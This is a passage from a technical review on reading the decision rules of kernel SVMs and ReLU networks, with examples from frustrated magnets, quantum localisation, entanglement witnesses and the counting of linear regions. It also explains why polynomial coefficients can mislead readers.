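Greitemann and colleagues then studied more complicated orders, with three mutually perpendicular spins in each cluster. They recovered tetrahedral order at rank 3, octahedral and dodecahedral order at rank 4, and icosahedral order at rank 6. Below rank 3, the tetrahedral decision function was only noise. The icosahedral order parameter has 183 terms, and its exact coefficients involve the golden ratio, 1.61803. Solving for it from the trained coefficients gave 1.61784. For tetrahedral order, the right pattern was already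 visible with 300 training samples.

When a phase has more than one order parameter, the SVM combines them. Liu and colleagues trained on a phase with two quadrupolar orders and found that the matrix B was a weighted sum of both patterns. The weights depended on which part of the phase the samples came from, so the combined rule could be misleading elsewhere in the same phase. Separating the two patterns solves this problem, and is possible only because the matrix is readable.

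### What the cluster and rank supply

Greitemann and colleagues write that their method needs no prior knowledge of whether an order exists or what type it is. This is fair for the particular order parameter, but the kernel fixes its general form. The order must fit inside a small cluster, repeat across the lattice, and have a squared size that is a polynomial of known degree in the spins. The data then determine which order parameter of this form is present.

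The rank is easier to choose. An analyst can try 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Liu and colleagues argue from crystal symmetries that 6 is enough. A kernel of higher rank can also return an order already found at a lower rank, but in a longer form. For example, a rank-4 kernel returned the square of the quadrupolar order parameter found at rank 2.

Choosing the cluster takes more knowledge. In the tests, it consisted of exactly the three spins that define the known order parameters. If a cluster is too large, the matrix shows a repeating pattern that reveals the right size, but large clusters take a lot of computation. At rank 6, three spins give 3,003 different products, while twelve give about 4.5 million. If the cluster is too small, the kernel can't express the order. *Unsupervised Interpretable Learning of Phases From Many-Qubit Systems* (2022), which applies the method to measurements of quantum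 systems, says that finding the best cluster and rank takes trial and error.

Later papers studied problems whose answers were less certain. *Identification of hidden order and emergent constraints in frustrated magnets* (2019) labels samples only by their simulation settings, so nobody has to know the phases in advance. *The view of TK-SVM on the phase hierarchy* (2020) studies a magnet on the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons. Physicists thought this magnet was a spin liquid, which stays disordered at low temperature, until they found its hidden orders. *Human-machine collaboration* (2024) investigates how a different magnet, a spin liquid, becomes ordered, and notes that the method can't detect order or constraints that extend beyond the cluster.

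### Many-body localisation

*Interpretable Machine Learning Study of Many-Body Localization Transition* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2019) studies a chain of quantum spins with random couplings. When the randomness is weak, the chain settles into thermal equilibrium and loses all trace of its starting state. When the randomness is strong, the chain keeps some memory of that state, which physicists call many-body localisation. Physicists can detect the transition in several ways, but they have no agreed order parameter for it like m².

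A quantum state of 12 spins assigns a probability to each of 2¹² = 4,096 spin configurations, and Zhang and colleagues used these probabilities as inputs. The linear kernel scored 47.5%, while every polynomial kernel of degree 2 or more scored above 96%. In the quadratic formula, the coefficients averaged about 22 for the squared terms pᵢ² and −0.0018 for the cross terms pᵢpⱼ. If the cross terms are negligible and the squares have equal coefficients, the rule is a threshold on Σ pᵢ². This sum is the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which is 1 when a single configuration has all the probability and 1/4,096 when the probability is spread evenly.

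Zhang and colleagues considered whether the more than eight million cross terms, though individually small, might matter together. Their average coefficient has little effect because the probabilities add up to 1. The sum of pᵢpⱼ over all pairs is therefore (1 − IPR)/2, so an equal coefficient of −0.0018 on every cross term would change the IPR's coefficient by only 0.0009. The cross coefficients also differ little from one another, with 97% of them between −0.2 and 0.2. For a state split evenly between two configurations, the squares contribute about 11 to f, while a typical cross term contributes at most 0.05.

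They also trained a linear SVM on the squares alone, which scored 99.90%. Using third or fourth powers gave 99.75% and 99.69%, so the data hardly favour squares over higher powers. This is unsurprising because the test states came from far inside the two phases, where many measures of concentration would tell the two phases apart.

The physical conclusion is less well supported than the match to the IPR. Zhang and colleagues call the decision function "analogous" to the IPR and note that the result depends on describing the states by spin configurations. Their chains had at most 14 spins, and physicists disagree about whether localisation in this sense is the same as many-body localisation. The phase boundary they report came from a Gaussian-kernel SVM, whose formula they couldn't read, rather than from the readable quadratic SVM.

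Lindner, Mohr and Pérez-Salinas (2026), in *A Basis-Dependent Kernel for Learning Quantum Phases of Matter*, build the IPR into the kernel instead of trying to discover it. They choose a few ways of describing a quantum state, usually one suited to each phase, calculate the IPR in each, and use the inner product of these values as the kernel. With two descriptions, the SVM's rule is a weighted sum of two IPRs and a constant. The rule is very short, but the physicist supplied nearly all of it beforehand. The kernel distinguished both phases of the Heisenberg XXZ chain, a standard quantum magnet, with up to 24 spins, although the phase boundary it found was shifted from the theoretical one for an infinite chain.

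### Entanglement witnesses

Some known rules in quantum physics are already linear. Two qubits, the basic units of quantum computers, are entangled if their joint state is not a mixture of independent states. One linear rule for detecting this is an entanglement witness, a weighted sum of measured averages that is zero or positive for every unentangled state and negative for some entangled ones. A linear SVM trained on the same averages has the same form.

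Greenwood, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-Learning-Derived Entanglement Witnesses*, trained linear SVMs with an L1 penalty on thousands of simulated states. The inputs were averages such as ⟨XX⟩, the mean product of the two results when both qubits are measured along the x axis. For one of the four Bell states, which are maximally entangled, the result was

W = 1 − ⟨XX⟩ + ⟨YY⟩ − ⟨ZZ⟩

The formula extracted for one Bell state matches the witness that physicists had already derived from theory, and so do the formulas for the other three Bell states. The formulas look tidy partly because Greenwood and colleagues removed coefficients smaller than 0.01.

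A short proof can replace testing here. In an independent state, the two qubits have direction vectors r and s, each of length at most 1, and ⟨XX⟩ = rₓsₓ, and similarly for ⟨YY⟩ and ⟨ZZ⟩. So W = 1 − (rₓsₓ − r_ys_y + r_zs_z). The bracket is the inner product of two vectors of length at most 1, so it can't exceed 1, and W can't be negative. A mixture of independent states averages their values of W, so its W can't be negative either, whereas the Bell state has W = −2.

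For three qubits, the SVM recovered a known witness for the GHZ state, another standard entangled state. For the W state, Greenwood and colleagues obtained a new witness with eight coefficients. It still worked when noise made up 42% of the state, compared with 38% for the standard method and 27% for a version with five coefficients. There was no known formula to compare either W-state witness with, so the evidence comes from tests on simulated states and on IBM's quantum hardware.

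The SVM's constant needs correcting because training puts the boundary midway between the classes, whereas a good witness should touch the set of unentangled states. In *An Exponential Reduction in Training Data Sizes*, Rosebush, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) took only the other coefficients from the SVM and set the constant by searching separately for the unentangled state that the rule misclassified most. Their coefficients for GHZ states of four and five qubits were within 6.5% and 1% of the theoretical ones, respectively.

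With a polynomial kernel, the rule corresponds to a measurement on several copies of the state at once. *Entanglement Classification via Witness Operators generated by Support Vector Machine* reports accuracies of up to 92% for two qubits and 98% for three. These are good accuracies for a classifier, but a witness must not misclassify any unentangled state. *Optimal Classification of Three-Qubit Entanglement with Cascaded Support Vector Machine* (2026) therefore calls its SVMs witness models "rather than a physical witness operator".

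Other recent work tries to find true witnesses. *Optimal entanglement witness of multipartite systems using support vector machine approach* (Mahdian and Mousavi, 2025) reports witnesses for two to four qubits that touch the unentangled set exactly when the algorithm succeeds. *A Universal Entanglement Witness Generator* (2026) uses machine learning to build witnesses for a chosen state and number of measurements. Its witness for the three-qubit W state made no errors on 30 million unentangled states. If those states were a random sample, the error rate is very probably below one in ten million, but only a proof like the one for the Bell state can rule out exceptions.

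### Conditions behind the successes

In the clearest successes, a few numbers determine the whole formula. The Ising rule has one repeated coefficient, the quadrupolar matrix has three weights, and the gauge theory rule repeats one product across 25 squares. Symmetry makes this possible. The researchers knew the symmetries beforehand and used them to average coefficients over sites, build features from clusters and recognise the patterns in the matrices.

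The data were also unusually good. Simulations gave thousands of samples with no measurement error, and the researchers could generate more from whichever part of a phase gave the clearest formula. Nearly all the labels were right, and the researchers had introduced the errors on purpose. The spine classifier used real measurements. It had more coefficients than training patients, and no symmetry related the coefficients to one another. There was also no textbook formula to help decide which value of C to trust.

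## How far can the coefficients be trusted?

Very different polynomials can make the same predictions, so even an exact formula's coefficients can mislead a reader who has no textbook formula to compare them with. A large coefficient may not mean that a term is important, and a positive one may not mean that the term pushes the prediction towards class +1.

### Changing the polynomial without changing the predictions

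Multiplying f by a function that is always positive changes no prediction. Take the circle rule, without its common factor of ⅔:

p(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 2.5

Multiplying it by 1 + x₁² gives

q(x) = x₁⁴ + x₁²x₂² − 1.5x₁² + x₂² − 2.5

Both polynomials assign the same class to every input. But q has an interaction term that p lacks, and its coefficient of x₁² is −1.5 instead of 1. Someone who saw only q might conclude that the variables interact and that a large x₁² counts against class +1. SVM training returns one particular f, but the margin and penalty determine which one, and other training methods would return a different f.

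A theorem from real algebraic geometry limits how much polynomials with the same boundary can differ. Guo (2024), in *On polynomial solutions to the minimal surface equation*, restates it from a textbook by Bochnak, Coste and Roy. Suppose a polynomial p is irreducible, meaning that it isn't a product of two non-constant polynomials, and takes both positive and negative values. Then every polynomial that is zero wherever p is zero has the form p·r for some polynomial r. If p is the quadratic polynomial for a circle, any quadratic with the same boundary must be a constant times p, because a non-constant r would raise the degree above 2. The ratios between its coefficients are therefore fixed.

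Any polynomial that is zero on the circle is a multiple of p. To prove this, we can divide the polynomial by p, treating both as polynomials in x₂. The remainder has the form a(x₁)x₂ + b(x₁). For each x₁ between −1.58 and 1.58, the circle contains two points, (x₁, t) and (x₁, −t), and the remainder must be zero at both. So at + b = 0 and −at + b = 0, which makes a and b zero for all these values of x₁. A polynomial in one variable with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere, so there is no remainder.

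The condition on signs matters. In three variables, x₁² + x₂² is irreducible but never negative, and it is zero only on the x₃ axis. The polynomial x₁ is also zero on that axis, but it is not a multiple of x₁² + x₂².

If a rule can be factored, the theorem applies to each factor that changes sign. Any polynomial with the same boundary as the XOR rule −x₁x₂ must be a multiple of both x₁ and x₂. A reader can therefore factor a formula and drop the factors that are always positive, which turns q back into the circle. But rounding errors in trained coefficients often hide such factors.

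*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) proves a version of the theorem that needs the boundary only inside an open region where the polynomial changes sign. For example, a short arc of a circle determines the whole circle. But the boundary there must be known exactly. Two SVMs trained on different samples have slightly different boundaries, and the theorem doesn't limit how far apart their coefficients can be.

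### Inputs that obey a constraint

If every input is −1 or +1, then x₁² − 1 is always zero, so the XOR rules −x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂ + 50(x₁² − 1) are the same classifier. The largest coefficient in the second rule is 50, but it multiplies zero and so has no effect on the classification.

When an input is coded as 0 or 1, x² = x, so the variable's own effect is the sum of its linear and squared coefficients. Expanding the kernel (x·z + 1)² gives each such variable a coefficient of 2wⱼ on xⱼ and wⱼ on xⱼ², for a total of 3wⱼ. A reader who looks only at the linear term misses a third of the effect.

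"One-hot" variables, which encode a category, behave similarly. Suppose that exactly one of red, green and blue is 1 and the others are 0. Then

f = 2·red − blue

f = 3·red + green − 1

give the same value for each colour, although green has no weight in one version and a positive weight in the other. Only the differences between the weights matter. A squared penalty selects the version whose weights add up to zero, with 5/3 for red, −1/3 for green and −4/3 for blue.

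Liu and colleagues describe in general how different coefficients can produce the same rule, for rules such as f = φᵀBφ + b. If φᵀDφ has the same value D₀ at every possible input for some matrix D, then replacing B with B + εD and b with b − εD₀ leaves f unchanged for any number ε. SVM training gives the version whose matrix has the smallest sum of squared entries. For that matrix, the products of its entries with the matching entries of D add up to zero.

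This explains the −½ in the quadrupolar matrix. Mₓₓ + M_yy + M_zz is always 1, and so is its square. The matching D has a 1 in each of the nine entries that pair these three features with themselves or one another. In the trained matrix, those nine entries are three 1s and six −½s, which add up to zero as required. The −½ therefore comes from the penalty and isn't a property of the magnet. Adding ½ to all nine entries and adjusting b gives the same classifier with no cross terms between Mₓₓ and M_yy.

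### Origin and units

The relative sizes of a polynomial's coefficients depend on the origin and units of its variables. For example, (x − 3)² − 1 has no linear term in x − 3, but when it is expanded to x² − 6x + 8, the linear coefficient is six times as large in magnitude as the squared one. Converting x from metres to centimetres, u = 100x, changes the function to 0.0001u² − 0.06u + 8 and raises that ratio to 600.

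Martini, Rosales and colleagues (2018) show in *Lost in translation* how this can reverse a ranking. They fitted a trait in five individuals by ordinary least squares, using two genetic markers and their product. They then subtracted each marker's mean and fitted the model again.

| Term | Original markers | Centred markers |
|---|---|---|
| Marker 1 | −0.97 | −2.11 |
| Marker 2 | 1.88 | 0.06 |
| Marker 1 × marker 2 | −1.14 | −1.14 |

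The predictions are identical, but marker 2's coefficient goes from the largest to the smallest. Subtracting marker 1's mean of 1.6 from its values turns part of the interaction into a linear effect of marker 2, whose coefficient becomes 1.88 − 1.14 × 1.6 = 0.06.

Moving the origin doesn't change the interaction's coefficient, because the interaction is the term with the highest degree. *A sufficient condition for penalized polynomial regression to be invariant to translations* (Martini, 2020) extends this to any term that isn't a factor of another term in the formula. In x₁²x₂ + x₃, for example, the coefficient of x₃ doesn't depend on the origin either.

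When all three coefficients were penalised, moving the origin also changed the predictions. The fifth individual's prediction fell from 0.92 to 0.59. Polynomial-kernel SVMs usually penalise lower-degree terms too, so centring the data before training generally produces a different classifier. Centring after training only rewrites the same classifier with different coefficients.

Deleting a low-degree term can make an interaction appear or disappear. When Martini and colleagues refitted their example by least squares without the linear term for marker 2, the interaction coefficient was −0.01 with the original markers and −1.16 with the centred ones. *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions* (2014) describes the traditional safeguard, the marginality principle, which keeps x₁ and x₂ in any model that contains x₁x₂. The paper also notes that the true process may lack those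 linear terms.

The logical operations AND and OR show how much depends on the coding. With inputs of 0 and 1, AND is x₁x₂, which looks like a pure interaction, and OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. With inputs s₁ and s₂ of −1 and +1, they become

AND = ¼(1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂)

OR = ¼(3 + s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂)

Now the single-variable effects are identical, and the interactions are equally large with opposite signs. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* to argue that effects need a unique definition before anyone interprets them.

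### Orthogonal terms and the input distribution

Orthogonal terms, such as ORCA's, provide such a definition. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) also uses them, requiring each effect to average zero and be orthogonal to the others. The result no longer depends on the origin or the units, but it does depend on the distribution used for the averages.

When x is spread evenly between 2 and 4, the linear part of the function (x − 3)² − 1 is zero and the quadratic part accounts for all the variance. When x is spread evenly between 1 and 3, the linear part accounts for 94%. Both descriptions are correct, because the curve falls and then rises over the first range but only falls over the second.

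Correlations between inputs also matter. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) notes that x₁x₂ is a pure interaction only if the two inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero. For two normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and a correlation of 0.5, a sum of x₁² and x₂² explains 64% of the variance of x₁x₂. ORCA's weighting treats the inputs as independent. In the spiral comparison, changing only the weighting changed the shares.

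Lengerich and colleagues argue that the best choice is the distribution of the real inputs, but this is seldom known and has to be estimated. In their model of Californian house prices, the uncorrected interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, because it included some of the strong effects of Los Angeles and San Francisco. The correction removed this error.

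### Correlated inputs and equally good models

If x₂ always equals x₁, the rules x₁, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ make the same predictions. If the two inputs are only nearly equal, chance variation in the training sample can determine which of these rules is learned. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, trace the problem to combinations of inputs that hardly vary in the data. For two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.99, x₁ − x₂ is such a combination. In least-squares regression, the estimated difference between their weights, w₁ − w₂, then has 199 times the variance of the estimated sum, w₁ + w₂, so a new sample can easily produce large weights with opposite signs.

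Expanding a polynomial creates correlations of this kind even when the original inputs have none. If x is spread evenly between 1 and 3, the correlation between x and x² is 0.99. Centring x before squaring it reduces the correlation to zero.

Sharma and colleagues studied regressions that predict the critical temperatures of superconductors and the movement of particles in simulated glass-forming liquids. The weights fluctuated between data sets, and inputs that measured nearly the same thing received weights of opposite sign. A squared penalty suppressed the fluctuations, but the weights then depended on the penalty's strength, even where performance hardly changed. They conclude that the penalty that gives the best predictions isn't necessarily the best for interpretation. The two Ising rules, with C = 10⁻⁶ and C = 10⁶, are an example from classification.

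In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation, in which many different functions in a class have about the same minimum error rate, the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes it to noise, which makes more models look about equally good. The effect may be weaker when labels are nearly deterministic. Medical and financial data are usually noisy, so a single accurate formula is weak evidence about the process behind them.

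Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, measured the effect in cancer data. The study trained logistic regressions, linear classifiers that convert f into a probability, to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using 1,000 genes. It trained 10,000 models, one for each of 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the patients. Strongly penalised models were on average only 0.21 percentage points more accurate than weakly penalised ones. The table shows in how many splits two genes ranked among the 50 most important.

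| Gene | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HMGCS2 | 73 | 0 |
| CCK | 2 | 87 |

Within each split, all models had the same training patients, so only the penalty could have caused the difference. An analyst who kept scikit-learn's default, C = 1, would have been on the weak-penalty side in every split, probably without knowing there was a choice. The rankings come from LIME, a tool that estimates each input's effect on individual predictions, so the problem isn't limited to raw coefficients.

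### A correct rule is not a causal claim

A coefficient can be unique, stable and useful for prediction without measuring a causal effect. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. A signal s determines the class, but the only measurements are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is an unrelated disturbance. The best rule is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. The weight on x₂ is as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁, although x₂ alone carries no information about the class.

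Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a classifier needs age to judge whether a reading is high. If blood pressure normally rises with age, the weight on age will be negative, but this doesn't mean that growing older protects against the disease.

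*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppressors as a form of collider bias. Blood pressure depends on both age and the disease. Among patients with the same blood pressure, the older ones are less likely to have the disease, even though age and the disease are unrelated in the whole population.

Training on new samples won't expose a suppressor, just as it wouldn't expose the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. Checking whether each input is associated with the class on its own can flag possible suppressors, but it would also flag both inputs in XOR, even though together they determine the class.

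Under the rule x₁ − x₂, f falls by 1 if the recorded x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays the same. This describes the classifier's output, not the effect of treating a patient. In this example, changing x₂ in a patient would not change the disease, and neither would changing x₁, just as treating a symptom needn't cure its cause. Rudin recommends studying causes with methods designed for causal inference instead of reading them from a single predictive model.

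### Checks to run before reading the coefficients

A user can test for most of these problems except the causal one, which needs outside evidence.

1. Simplify the formula. Use known constraints, such as x² = x for inputs of 0 and 1, and drop factors that are always positive. State the origin and units of every variable.

2. Refit on resamples. Draw perhaps 100 samples of the training cases with replacement, train on each, expand the results and record the range of every coefficient. Then repeat this for other values of C with similar accuracy. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes related methods that report a variable's importance as a range or distribution over all near-optimal models. An average can hide disagreement. When Bensmail refitted a published biomarker workflow on 20 resamples, the averaged list had 50 genes, but no single refit had more than 23 of them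 in its own top 50.

3. Compare contributions on real cases instead of raw coefficients. Move one variable from a low to a high typical value, keep the others at their recorded values, and note how much f changes and how often the class flips. Rewriting the polynomial affects neither result, and the flips also stay the same if someone multiplies f by a positive function. Variables that are tied together, such as pelvic incidence and its two components in the spine data, have to move together, or the test uses impossible patients.

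4. Test predictions away from the training data. In the circle example, x₁² + x₂² − 2.5 and x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + x₂² − 2.5 agree at all eight training points, because every point lies on an axis. At (1, 1), the circle rule gives −0.5 and the other rule gives 2.5, so they predict different classes. Resampling the eight points can't show which is right. That takes labelled cases from elsewhere, such as another hospital or a later year.

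## Why does a neural network's decision boundary resist being written out?

A few neural networks have coefficients that an analyst can check. The simplest network is a single unit that passes a weighted sum, w·x + b, through the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and predicts class +1 when the result is above ½. Since σ(t) is above ½ exactly when t is positive, the prediction is the sign of w·x + b, and the boundary is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0.

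A sigmoid at the output of a larger network doesn't bend the decision boundary either; only the hidden units can do that. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) notes that such a network decides by the number that goes into the sigmoid.

### Squaring units

If the hidden units square their weighted sums, so that σ(t) = t², the whole network is a polynomial. One hidden layer gives degree 2, and every further layer doubles the degree, so L layers give degree 2ᴸ. Bilinear layers, which multiply pairs of weighted sums, double it in the same way. A network with two hidden layers of one unit each might compute

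f(x) = ((x₁ + x₂ + 1)² − 4)² − 1

This takes seven weights and biases. Multiplying it out gives all 15 monomials of degree 4 or less, including the constant.

The polynomial grows much faster with depth than the network does. A network with ten inputs and ten layers of ten units has only 1,111 weights and biases. Its exact polynomial has degree 1,024 and can have about 3.7 × 10²³ monomials, too many to print.

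Most networks in use have other hidden units, such as sigmoids or ReLUs. A weighted sum of sigmoids stays bounded, so f can't be a useful polynomial, for the same reason as with a Gaussian SVM. This leaves open whether some polynomial has the same sign as f everywhere, which would be enough for a classifier. For ReLU networks, a very small example shows that there may be no such polynomial.

### A diamond that no polynomial can match

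The example has two inputs and four hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₂) − 1

The first two terms add up to |x₁| and the next two to |x₂|, so f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1. The boundary is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1).

Suppose a polynomial p is negative inside the diamond and positive outside it, like f. By continuity, p is zero on the diamond's boundary. The edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1) consists of the points (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1. Substituting these into p gives a polynomial in t that is zero for infinitely many values of t, so it is zero for every t. But t = 2 gives the point (2, −1), which is outside the diamond. There f is 2 but p is 0, which contradicts the assumption that p is positive outside the diamond.

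The mismatch also extends off the line. The polynomial p is zero on the whole line, so it has x₁ + x₂ − 1 as a factor. Taking out this factor as often as possible gives p = (x₁ + x₂ − 1)ᵏ r, where r is zero at only finitely many points of the line. Since p changes sign across the edge of the diamond, k must be odd, and an odd power also changes sign across the rest of the line. Therefore, p is negative in whole areas beyond the corners where the network is positive.

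The simplest polynomial that is zero on all four edges and negative inside the diamond is

p(x) = 2(x₁² + x₂²) − (x₁² − x₂²)² − 1

At (2, 0), p is −9, while the network's output is 1. However, if both inputs lie between −1 and 1, p always has the same sign as the network's output, because the extended edges leave that square at the corners of the diamond. Any larger square contains points where p has the wrong sign. Whether a network has a polynomial rule can therefore depend on the range of inputs the rule must cover.

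The same argument works for any ReLU network whose boundary contains a flat piece that stops or bends, if the network has the same sign on both sides of that piece's extension. The argument probably covers nearly all trained ReLU networks with two or more inputs. Exceptions include max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁), which equals x₁. With one input, the boundary is usually a finite set of points, and some polynomial changes sign at exactly those points.

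An exact rule for the diamond needs either absolute values or a list of cases:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1 if x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ − 1 if x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ < 0

f(x) = −x₁ + x₂ − 1 if x₁ < 0 and x₂ ≥ 0

f(x) = −x₁ − x₂ − 1 if x₁ < 0 and x₂ < 0

This is short enough to read. The trouble with larger networks is the number of cases.

### Counting the cases

Each case corresponds to a linear region, a part of the input space on which the network is one fixed linear function. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a hyperplane, and the hyperplanes cut the input space into regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the largest possible number for N units on n inputs, based on a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky:

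(N choose 0) + (N choose 1) + … + (N choose n)

For 20 units on 10 inputs, the sum is 616,666 regions. The network has 241 weights and biases, but the list of cases would need 11 numbers per region, or about 6.8 million in total, plus the conditions for each case.

The decision boundary skips any region where f keeps the same sign throughout, but it can still have many pieces. For example, the boundary of max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 1 has three straight pieces, one where both inputs are positive and two where only one is. With d inputs instead of two, each non-empty set of positive inputs gives its own flat piece, so there are 2ᵈ − 1 pieces, or 1,023 for ten inputs. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) derives the more general count 2ᵈ − 2ᵐ, where m depends on the signs of the weights and is 0 in this example.

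### Folding and depth

Extra layers can multiply the number of regions, which Montúfar and colleagues explain as folding. A layer can map different inputs to the same values, and later layers then treat all of those inputs the same way. In the diamond network, the absolute values fold four quadrants onto one, so a single edge becomes four.

Take one input x between 0 and 1 and a layer of two units that computes

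t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

The function t rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1, so 0.2 and 0.8 both become 0.4. Applying t twice gives two peaks, applying it three times gives four, and ten layers give 512. The ten-layer network's output crosses ½ at 1,024 points, so a polynomial that changes sign at the same points needs a degree of at least 1,024. The network has only 20 hidden units. If those 20 units were in a single hidden layer, they would produce at most 21 linear pieces on one input, so the output could cross ½ at most 21 times.

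For n inputs and L hidden layers of widths N₁ to N_L, each at least n, Montúfar and colleagues prove that some choice of weights gives at least

⌊N₁/n⌋ⁿ × … × ⌊N_{L−1}/n⌋ⁿ × [(N_L choose 0) + … + (N_L choose n)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The table applies both formulas to two inputs and layers of 20 units.

| Hidden layers | Total units | Most regions with all units in one layer | Regions possible with separate layers |
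|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 211 | 211 |
| 2 | 40 | 821 | at least 21,100 |
| 3 | 60 | 1,831 | at least 2,110,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 5,051 | at least 21,100,000,000 |

Similarly, *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) proves that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers in idealised versions of transformers, the networks behind current language models.

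### Trained networks have fewer regions

Networks can have these numbers of regions when their weights are carefully chosen. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied how many regions networks have in practice. They counted activation regions, within which each hidden unit stays either on or off. A network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, and the two numbers are usually close.

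Under certain conditions on the weights and biases, the average number of regions per unit of volume has a proven upper bound that doesn't depend on depth. A network with N hidden units and n inputs is expected to have roughly Nⁿ/n! regions, however the units are arranged in layers.

In one experiment, networks with three layers of 32 units were trained to memorise random points in the plane with random labels, a task on which extra regions should help. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions before training. Training raised the number only by a small factor, whatever the learning rate. Montúfar's bound shows that some choice of weights would give a network of this size over 34 million regions.

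In one experiment, lines through images of handwritten digits crossed about 96 regions, which is the number of hidden units. The theoretical maximum along a line is 33³ = 35,937, which *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses to normalise such counts.

Hanin and Rolnick argue that a unit in a later layer creates many regions only if its weighted sum crosses the switching point many times. This requires very steep functions or closely coordinated weights, like those in the folding example. Random starting weights rarely meet either condition, and gradient-based training seems to have difficulty finding weights that do.

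More recent estimates also put the number of regions far below the theoretical upper bound. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) reports that networks with layers of 128 units had about 4,400 regions at depth 2, where the bound is 66 million, and 7,060 at depth 4, where it is 4.4 × 10¹⁵. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reviews several other studies, including one that found relatively simple regions near the data.

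This is good evidence against the claim that depth makes networks exponentially complicated in practice, but it doesn't make them readable. The figure of 616,666 is the maximum number of regions for a single hidden layer, and almost any random choice of weights reaches it exactly. Hanin and Rolnick's own formula gives about 18 trillion regions for 96 units on ten inputs. The patients in a data set of 1,000 can fall into at most 1,000 of those regions, and the next patient may fall into a different one.

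Even working out how long the list would be is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) compares six definitions of a linear region and proves that exact counting is #P-hard under all of them, so there is probably no efficient method. For networks with two or more hidden layers, approximating the number is also NP-hard under most definitions.

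### Decision trees

A ReLU network can be rewritten exactly in several ways. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network equals a decision tree with a linear function at each leaf. The tree tests whether each unit is on, and the results determine which linear function applies. The diamond's tree tests whether x₁ is positive, then whether x₂ is, so it has four leaves.

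Decision trees are considered readable because they usually have few leaves and ask about one variable at a time. The tree for the network with 20 units and ten inputs has up to 616,666 leaves, and a path can involve 20 questions, each about a weighted sum of all ten inputs, such as "is 0.31x₁ − 1.20x₂ + … above 0.4?" *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* describes finding and storing all the parts as a challenge.

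Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, used the relationship between networks and trees in the other direction, building a small network to represent a large tree. M neurons in their network stand for a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 20 neurons can replace over a million leaves. This compactness was the advantage for them, and they trained the network to classify molecules.

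### Tropical formulas

Tropical algebra replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with addition. The ordinary monomial x₁²x₂ becomes 2x₁ + x₂, and a tropical polynomial is the maximum of several such linear functions. The difference between two tropical polynomials is a tropical rational function. *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this description of ReLU networks, and *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks* (2020) restates the earlier paper's main theorem that every ReLU network with integer weights is a tropical rational function.

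The conversion separates positive weights from negative ones, as *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains. For a single unit,

max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) = max(2x₁ + 1, 3x₂) − 3x₂

Repeating this layer by layer turns the whole network into one maximum minus another. The decision boundary is where the two are equal, which *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (2024) describes for real-valued weights too. If negative weights are allowed inside the maximum, the diamond becomes

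f(x) = max(x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂) − 1

This is exact and short, but adding maxima multiplies the number of terms, because max(a, b) + max(c, d) is the maximum of a + c, a + d, b + c and b + d. Twenty units can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 terms. An analyst can delete terms that are never the largest, but with ten inputs up to 616,666 may remain, one for each region.

The geometric form of the theorem also places the decision boundary inside a larger set of creases, where any two terms of the combined maximum tie. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) points out that earlier work could therefore give only upper bounds on the number of boundary pieces. It counts the pieces exactly, and its first example compares two classifiers with 491 and 254 pieces. The exact count is still a rough measure, since a long piece counts the same as a tiny one.

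### Exact pictures of a slice

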